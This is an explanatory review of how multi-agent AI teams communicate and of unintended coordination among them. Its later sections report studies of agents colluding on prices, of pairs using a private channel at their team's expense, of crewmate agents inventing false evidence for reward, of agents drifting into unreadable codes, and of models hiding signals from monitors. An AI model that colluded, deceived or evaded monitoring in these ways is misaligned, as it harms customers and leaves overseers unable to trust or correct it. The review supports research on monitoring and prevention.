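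Two other much-quoted figures, error amplification of 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams, are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on records of what the agents wrote. Teams got tasks wrong only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

The teams in these tests had at most four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both tokens per agent and total tokens rose. The team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent does not necessarily build the best application.

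### How prompted teams fail

The best-known catalogue of failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, who examined seven popular frameworks for building teams. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises their results. On more than 200 tasks, teams often did hardly better than a single agent. The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups:

- **Faulty set-up**, about 42 per cent of failures: for example, unclear roles or no rule for when to stop.
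- **Misalignment between agents**, about 37 per cent: information does not reach the agent that needs it, or agents work from conflicting assumptions.
- **Poor checking**, the remaining fifth or so: the team accepts a wrong result, or the wrong agent ends the task too early.

Only the second group concerns the channel directly. A perfect channel would not have prevented most of these failures.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked more closely at the messages themselves. Their agents discussed questions on medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects over several rounds. Nearly half of 7,300 discussions ended with a wrong answer, and Pitre and colleagues sorted the errors in 3,211 of these. For comparison, they labelled 500 discussions that ended correctly:

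| Share of discussions with this error | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Agents made reasoning mistakes equally often in both groups, so the difference was in whether the team corrected them. Teams often went wrong in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers and started to agree on a wrong one. The equal rates of mistakes are more informative than the failure to correct them, because any team with a wrong final answer must have left errors uncorrected.

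Increasing the team from three agents to seven made reasoning errors less common, but the majority more often overrode a member who had the right answer, and the overall failure rate did not fall significantly. Letting agents look up evidence cut failures from 75 to 36 per cent on two sets of questions. In most of these discussions, every agent had the same question and the same general knowledge, so their messages contained opinions and few new observations, while a search gave the team information that none of its members had.

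Agents that act in an environment do have different observations, and each agent's sensible decisions can gradually make the team less coordinated. Park, Kang and Kwon, in *Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective*, call this coordination drift. To counter it, they add a coordinator that combines the agents' information into a shared context and guides the team's decisions. Nayyar and colleagues imagined a similar coordinator for their proofs, but this one is a real part of the system and has to receive reports.

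### Training language models to speak and listen

Other researchers train the models themselves. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates do jobs in a small grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. Players see only what happens in the room they are in. When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice, then they all vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their jobs or ejecting the imposter.

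The final result says little about whether any particular message was useful, which is the same problem that agents with meaningless symbols face. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals:

1. **Listening.** Between messages, the training program asks each crewmate who the imposter is. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the crewmate gives to the true imposter. It is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 0.11 for 0.9.
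2. **Speaking.** After each message, the program adds up the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the true imposter. The speaker's reward is the change in this sum. If a message moves three crewmates from 30 to 50 per cent, the speaker earns 0.6.

Eccles and colleagues found that rewarding a speaker for influencing its listener failed completely. Here, the reward covers only influence that moves the listener towards the truth, which the training program has access to.

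The untrained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a version with 7 billion both won fewer than 20 per cent of their games. Crewmates trained by reinforcement learning on the game's outcome alone did better than both, but voted almost at random. With the listening signal and the speaking reward added, crewmates won twice as often as with reinforcement learning alone and more than three times as often as the larger untrained model. Most of the gain came from the listening signal. The speaking reward added relatively little because the models already shared their suspicions in clear English. Against imposters trained specifically to beat them, the crewmates still won 51 to 56 per cent of games.

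Sarkar and colleagues did not include a game without discussion, so their results show that training taught crewmates to use discussion better, but not how much discussion itself helped. Crewmates sometimes made up evidence against the true imposter, because the speaking reward was as high for a convincing lie as for a true report.

Later projects have extended this approach. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes a training arena that records each game's hidden and public information and uses these records to reward agents for reading others correctly and for influencing group decisions. Qiu, Xu and Yue model teams that write and code together as a Dec-POMDP and use centralised training, with a reward based on quality, speed and coordination overhead. Their teams worked three times as fast as single agents. Several agents working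 in parallel can be faster without communicating any better, so the speed-up alone is weak evidence that the agents learned to communicate well.

### Do they keep speaking English?

Reward can pull trained models away from ordinary language. Sarkar and colleagues penalized models for straying from the original model's word choices. When the penalty was too low, after a few rounds of training every model trained by reinforcement learning began to send random tokens rather than a more efficient code, and its results stopped improving.

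When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes raised their score by learning to say nothing in discussions. Only the imposter spoke, so they voted out whoever had spoken and won nearly every game. Silence had become a message, as in the example where robots used it to mean "no change". The convention would fail if the imposter knew about it or if one crewmate did not follow it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented the convention by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that the others had to remain understandable to a partner that would not adapt.

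Agents can also deliberately develop a more efficient code. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a game about a sick alien. A stranger at the scene can see the symptoms, a doctor at the other end of the line knows the treatments, and the patient gets worse if they talk for too long (Schmidt Sciences, *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages*, 2026). As in the model by Liu, You and Zhang, the information is divided and every message carries a penalty.

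Over repeated rounds, the agents moved from English to a language that people could not understand. In one example from *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), an instruction shrank from a full sentence to "@D8fB". Nobody had told the agents to use a code, and they had no reason to hide anything. The new languages were systematic, with agents combining smaller parts to make new expressions.

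The agents invented a language only when they were under pressure to be brief, ran on a strong model, and could agree on conventions in a discussion after each round. New agents could then learn it just by seeing it in use, even if they ran on weaker models that could not have invented it. Chauhan and Bera's agents, by contrast, seldom succeeded with a partner from another training run.

Discussions of this kind need not lead to a private language. In *CoopReflect* (2026), by Cui, Tang and colleagues, language models that drive simulated cars debrief together to learn what to tell one another. The models' messages were easier for people to understand than those of earlier methods, and the cars cooperated better.

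Language models can understand text that is unreadable to people, even without developing a convention together. In BabelTele, a method arxiviq describes in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, one model compresses a text into dense strings of symbols and mixed languages, and a different model decodes it with no extra training. This shortened the text by up to 72 per cent with almost no loss of meaning, so a designer who wants to save tokens has a reason to give up readable messages, even if the agents would not do so themselves.

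Outside such experiments, agents invent many expressions, but few catch on. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), by Henry Price, Andrea Baronchelli and others, traces new names through 2.56 million messages from simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Names spread mostly among agents close to the one that coined them. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names did better. Baronchelli's *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) mentions agents that began to call independent reviewers "cold hands", though nobody had told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. An outsider can read such words without understanding what they mean to the group.

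Codes can also be unstable. In a signalling game in *From Signals to Structure* (2026), a sender gradually changed what its established signals meant, and the receiver's accuracy dropped late in the game. The experiments used one small model and few repetitions, so other models may use more stable codes.

### How much of the theory has been put to the test?

According to the theory, a team whose members can message each other without penalty can do no better than a single decision-maker that knows everything they know. Tran and Kiela's results fit this well. They predict exceptions when a single agent loses track of a long context. These exceptions arise because the theory assumes a decision-maker with perfect memory and unlimited time to think, and language models have neither.

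The theory also implies that messages are useless when every agent already sees the full state. The crafting task comes close to this case, and teams did worst there. Teams still did better with messages than without them, probably because agents that split a job need to know what the others have done. One agent could have done the task alone, so this need arose from the designer's choice to divide it.

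The main gap in the evidence is the lack of a direct test of communication when information is divided among the agents. In a Dec-POMDP, agents can pool their information only by communicating, whereas the single agents in Kim and colleagues' and Tran and Kiela's tests had access to everything. Among Us and the alien rescue do divide the information. A direct test would train the same models on such a game twice, once with normal messages and once with blank ones, and compare the final scores and the number of games needed to reach them. Comparing the number of games would show whether a channel helps the models learn in fewer games, which none of these experiments measured.

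Benchmarks of fixed size cannot test the results on planning complexity. But researchers could gradually add private facts to a game and check whether performance drops faster in silent teams than in teams that talk, as it did on Khan and Gini's larger grids.

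## Can the same channel produce coordination nobody intended?

Pynadath and Tambe's proof that a team with free messages can act as a single decision-maker holds for any shared reward, including one that doesn't match what the designer wanted. If the reward has a loophole that takes two agents to exploit, a channel can help them exploit it just as it helps them lift a load. The result is unintended coordination, meaning joint behaviour that raises the agents' reward but that the designer did not want.

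### A loophole that takes two robots

In an invented example, two warehouse robots earn points for every parcel they scan, and the designer wants each parcel scanned once. A robot that scans only new parcels earns 6 points per step, whatever its partner does. The robots can also pass old parcels back and forth and scan them again, which earns each of them 10 points per step. A robot that tries this alone earns nothing. If its partner joins in with probability *p*, rescanning earns 10*p* on average, so it beats scanning new parcels only if *p* is above 0.6.

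Suppose each robot, while learning, tries rescanning at random in 5 per cent of steps. Without messages, both try it together in only 0.25 per cent of steps. An attempt earns half a point on average, so both robots learn to avoid rescanning.

Now suppose that each robot announces an attempt before it acts, and that a partner that was going to work honestly joins in half the time. Exactly one robot plans an attempt in 9.5 per cent of steps, and half of these become joint attempts. Both robots plan one in another 0.25 per cent, so joint attempts occur in about 5 per cent of steps, or once in 20.

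Making an attempt still earns less than honest work, at 5.25 points on average compared with 6. But joining an announced attempt already earns 10, so the robots learn to join more often. Once they join more than 60 per cent of the time, starting an attempt also earns more than honest work. If the robots pooled their points, as agents in a Dec-POMDP do, *p* would only have to exceed 0.3, because a robot that joins in would also count the 10 points it secures for its partner.

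A single controller of both robots would also choose to rescan, so the loophole comes from a mistake in the reward, not from the channel. Without messages, the difficulty of coordinating happened to keep the robots from exploiting that mistake.

### What free messages can change in a game

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that bind nobody and do not directly affect anyone's payoff. Under the definition in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, each agent learns its private information, all agents send messages that everyone sees, and then they act. The parcel robots are playing a version of a standard game called the stag hunt. It has two equilibria, a safe one where both robots work honestly and a risky one with a higher payoff where both rescan.

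Cheap talk cannot rule out the safe equilibrium, because the robots can get stuck sending random messages and ignoring the ones they receive. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that the usual tests for discarding implausible equilibria don't help here. Those tests depend on how an agent would interpret a message that nobody normally sends, but babbling agents send every message.

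However, cheap talk can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) credits Joseph Farrell with showing that cheap talk can help players choose among several equilibria, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel with showing that such messages can carry information. For example, *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) describes two firms that want to divide a market, where each may prefer certain regions without the other knowing which. By talking first, they can agree on a division that suits both.

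The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that an announcement may not be credible even when both players would gain from acting on it. Suppose the parcel example is changed so that an honest robot earns 8 points when its partner tries to rescan, because it picks up the parcels its partner leaves. Rescanning together still earns each robot 10. A robot that plans to work honestly now does better if its partner tries to rescan, so it would announce "rescan" too. Since a robot would make this announcement whatever it planned to do, its partner learns nothing from it.

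*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model of two groups that may distrust each other. Every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate, so messages carry no information if sending them doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. They carry some information if sending a given message reduces the payoff slightly more for some types than for others.

One reply to Aumann is that a robot may choose its message before it has decided what to do. If it expects its partner to believe "rescan", it does best by rescanning, which earns 10 points instead of 8. Experiments with people also suggest that talk often works. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), groups of four playing repeated games almost never cooperated without talking. When they could chat before each game, all four cooperated in the large majority of games.

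Aumann's objection also depends on the agents having partly different interests. If the robots pool their points, neither has any reason to mislead the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes more generally that agents with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces its action and the rest follow. Cheap talk is therefore most credible in a team with a shared reward, even if that reward is the wrong one.

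### High prices without any channel

Agents can also coordinate in unwanted ways without messages. Economists have studied this most closely in pricing, and they call it collusion when firms together keep prices high at their customers' expense.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations of two competing firms that set prices by Q-learning. Each firm chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price each had charged. The firms could not send messages, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price, meaning the price at which neither firm would gain by changing its price alone. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for one step, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to the old level. The researchers concluded that the firms had learned to punish undercutting.

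Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of firms. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67, so the high prices were real. The explanation did less well in four tests on the trained firms, with learning switched off:

- **Raising a price.** When one firm raised its price to the monopoly level, the other still responded with a cut in 960 pairs. The response therefore did not single out cheating.
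- **Returning to the old price.** In 914 pairs, prices ended up in the same place from any starting point, so they would have recovered after any disturbance.
- **Cheating well.** A one-step price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best possible way of cheating raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The firms had never found it.
- **Changing partners.** When firms from different training runs met, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

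The last result resembles what Chauhan and Bera found when they paired senders and receivers from different runs. In both cases the agents had learned a convention that worked only with their own partner.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) reached a different conclusion about similar Q-learning firms. They copied a running market, forced one firm to cut its price in the copy, and compared its rival's next price in the two versions. The rival's cut was 1.3 times as large as the forced cut, whereas a firm maximising only its current profit would have matched less than half of it. Cheating lost money, so Tran and Yu count this as punishment. But they tested only simple one-step deviations, and they also found that firms cut prices after a rival raised its price. The two papers therefore agree on most of the behaviour and differ mainly on how much evidence is needed to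 show that cheating is unprofitable.

Other critics doubt that the simulations apply to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that Q-learning firms do not collude if they explore enough, and that there is little evidence that real firms use Q-learning much. The simulated firms in the original work also learned slowly. At one price change per hour, a million steps would take 114 years. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) shows that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster in some runs.

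Some evidence also comes from real markets. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a study in which margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two stations and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. Margins alone cannot show how the algorithms kept prices up.

Language models can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), some do so even when the cheapest seller wins every customer. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that the effect shrinks as the number of sellers rises. Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. When a language model faced a Q-learning firm, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

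### Giving sellers a channel

Coordinating without communication gets harder with more agents, as it did for robots that had to lift a load at the same moment, so a channel should matter more in larger markets. *Winning at Any Cost* (Schlechtinger et al., 2021) reports that earlier studies found communication vital for collusion, especially among more than two firms.

An early comparison with language models supports the view that communication strongly increases collusion. In *Shall We Team Up* (2024), firms that could not communicate raised their prices after about 200 rounds, but not as far as a cartel would. Firms that could exchange messages explicitly agreed on prices within the first 30 rounds and earned as much as a cartel would.

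Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, found a weaker effect in a market where the buyers were language models too. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, so the competitive price was $90. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In some sessions, the sellers could message one another. The researchers then tested two kinds of pressure on sellers with this channel: an overseer that read their messages, and a note from the chief executive threatening to shut down any seller with low margins.

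| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers with a channel more often planned to coordinate than sellers without one, and they asked for higher prices. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that communication increases collusion. But the difference in trade prices is uncertain, because the 95 per cent intervals overlap, and the sellers with a channel earned less in total. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, so the sellers with a channel probably lost many sales by asking too much. The lost sales also hurt buyers, who would have gained from those trades.

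Talk about cooperating may not lead to a cartel. Tran and Yu gave two language models private information about an asset's value and let them trade. Large orders move the price against the traders, so a cartel would agree to trade less. The traders could send each other messages of up to 30 words. Of the relevant messages from one model, Qwen3-8B, 84 per cent proposed acting together, but 54 per cent proposed trading more and 10 per cent proposed trading less. The traders ended up trading far more aggressively than competitors should, and Qwen3-8B never threatened to punish a partner who broke an agreement.

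Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, put three sellers in a market for ten rounds. Each unit cost them 10, the cheapest seller won the sale, and all three could broadcast a message every round. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or more. They ran each of three sets of prompts five times:

- With a plain description of the market, one run was collusive.
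- With added advice to value long-term returns, none was.
- With that advice and a patient, reward-seeking personality, three were.

Huang and colleagues say such collusion is possible "even without explicit coordination channels", but the sellers had a channel in every run, so the experiment cannot show what the channel contributed. The differences between prompts are also uncertain because each set had five runs.

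In another of their experiments, agents formed an alliance through ordinary actions, which could serve as signals, as in Witsenhausen's example. Three agents each needed ten hours on a shared processor, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage of its work could move one other agent to the front of the queue. Agent A moved agent C forward in four of six trials and never moved agent B forward. C often returned the favour. When favours were free, A and C tended to use up the cheap hours and leave B unable to finish. A fee of $80 per favour made the alliance short-lived.

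### A private channel inside a cooperative team

Unlike sellers, who are supposed to compete, the agents in a Dec-POMDP are supposed to work together. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion inside cooperative teams, where two members might favour themselves at the team's expense. In one task, agents divide up software jobs. Each knows its own skills and picks one job, and the team loses points if two pick the same one. All the agents can talk on a public channel.

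The researchers then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel as well, without suggesting any improper use for it. They compared teams with and without this channel across 19 models, using the same ten random set-ups for each. They measured two things:

- **What the agents wrote.** Another language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. The private channel raised the rating by 0.51 on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.35 to 0.71.
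- **What the agents did.** The researchers compared how much reward the pair and the other agents each missed through their own choices. The pair's advantage grew by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no reliable change.

The higher rating may not mean much. On one of the rating scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one published message from a private channel, an agent says which job it wants and suggests avoiding duplicates. Nakamura and colleagues also note that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

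One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did change its behaviour, and its pairs gained a clear advantage from the private channel when tested on 50 set-ups instead of ten. The researchers chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, so they treat the result as exploratory.

Private channels had more effect when the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, with the pair's advantage rising in 15 of the 19 models. A pair's success also depended on its position in the team. In a simulated hospital, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aim, but pairs of ordinary departments often could not, because they had few useful actions.

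### Why safety researchers worry about collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines AI collusion broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The definition covers agents that share a goal their designers would reject, like the parcel robots, and competitors that stop competing. The report raises three main concerns.

One concern is that a group of agents may be able to do things that no member can do alone, such as getting around safeguards tested on each model separately. Another is that many safety methods rely on AI systems not cooperating with one another. When one model checks another's work, for example, the check fails if the two coordinate to let bad work through. The last concern is that collusion in markets may be too fast, large or subtle for people to notice.

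The report also expects ordinary coordination failures to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. But collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at reaching an outcome that suits them and not their designers.

Agents still often fail to coordinate even when coordination is the goal. In one experiment in the report, two language models drove cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Without special training, they failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When one had learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India, they failed in 31 of 40. Agents that have this much trouble coordinating are unlikely to sustain complicated collusion, although simple collusion may need less coordination than the task itself.

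### What restrictions on the channel cost

Designers can require human-readable messages, limit how much agents send, or limit which agents can message each other. Each restriction may also make the intended task harder.

Readable messages let a monitor see an agreement as it forms. They use more tokens than compressed text such as BabelTele's, but they don't necessarily lower performance. Sarkar and colleagues' models learned better when they stayed close to ordinary English. Keeping messages readable also takes continued effort, because agents under pressure to be brief can drift into private codes.

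A monitor has to influence the agents as well as read their messages. The overseer in the double auction warned sellers that they could lose their licences. If it found clear collusion, it limited their messages to five characters. The average price fell from $90.52 to $86.24, and here the intervals do not overlap. But when the chief executive also pressed for profit, the overseer made almost no difference. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion between agents told to collude. A smaller language model gave lower collusion ratings to the same kind of conversation, so a smaller monitor may miss some collusion that a better one would catch. Models can also hide signals in text that looks ordinary, so a readable transcript may not reveal everything they communicated.

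Narrow channels keep much of the benefit of communication. In *HiComm*'s StarCraft and football tests, teams limited to short queries kept about two-thirds of the gain from full observation. But a narrow channel may not stop unwanted coordination. The parcel robots need only one bit to announce an attempt, and the pricing algorithms coordinated without messages.

Limiting what agents can say may help more. If the parcel robots can send only sensor readings, they cannot directly announce that they are about to rescan. They might still learn to use a particular reading as a code, but they would have to discover it first. The restriction would also rule out announcements that help with the intended task, such as which shelf a robot plans to clear next.

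Cutting links between agents can backfire. In *Colosseum*, teams in which every agent could talk to every other did better at the task and were less susceptible to collusion through a private channel than teams with fewer links. False claims also spread less when agents were at most two links apart, because honest agents could check them with others. In Kim and colleagues' web research test, teams with no links did much worse than teams that debated.

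Changing an agent's partners can break up a learned convention, as it did for the pricing firms. But it also destroys useful conventions, such as the codes Chauhan and Bera's agents had learned. The disruption may not last, because Calvano and colleagues' firms partly recovered their high prices when they could keep learning with their new partners.

Designers can also leave the channel open and check what agents do. Nakamura and colleagues significantly reduced the spread of false claims by verifying agents' statements, and they recommend closer checks on agents that control shared resources. A log that rejects repeat scans would remove the parcel robots' reward for rescanning, and the robots could still use every message that helps them work honestly.
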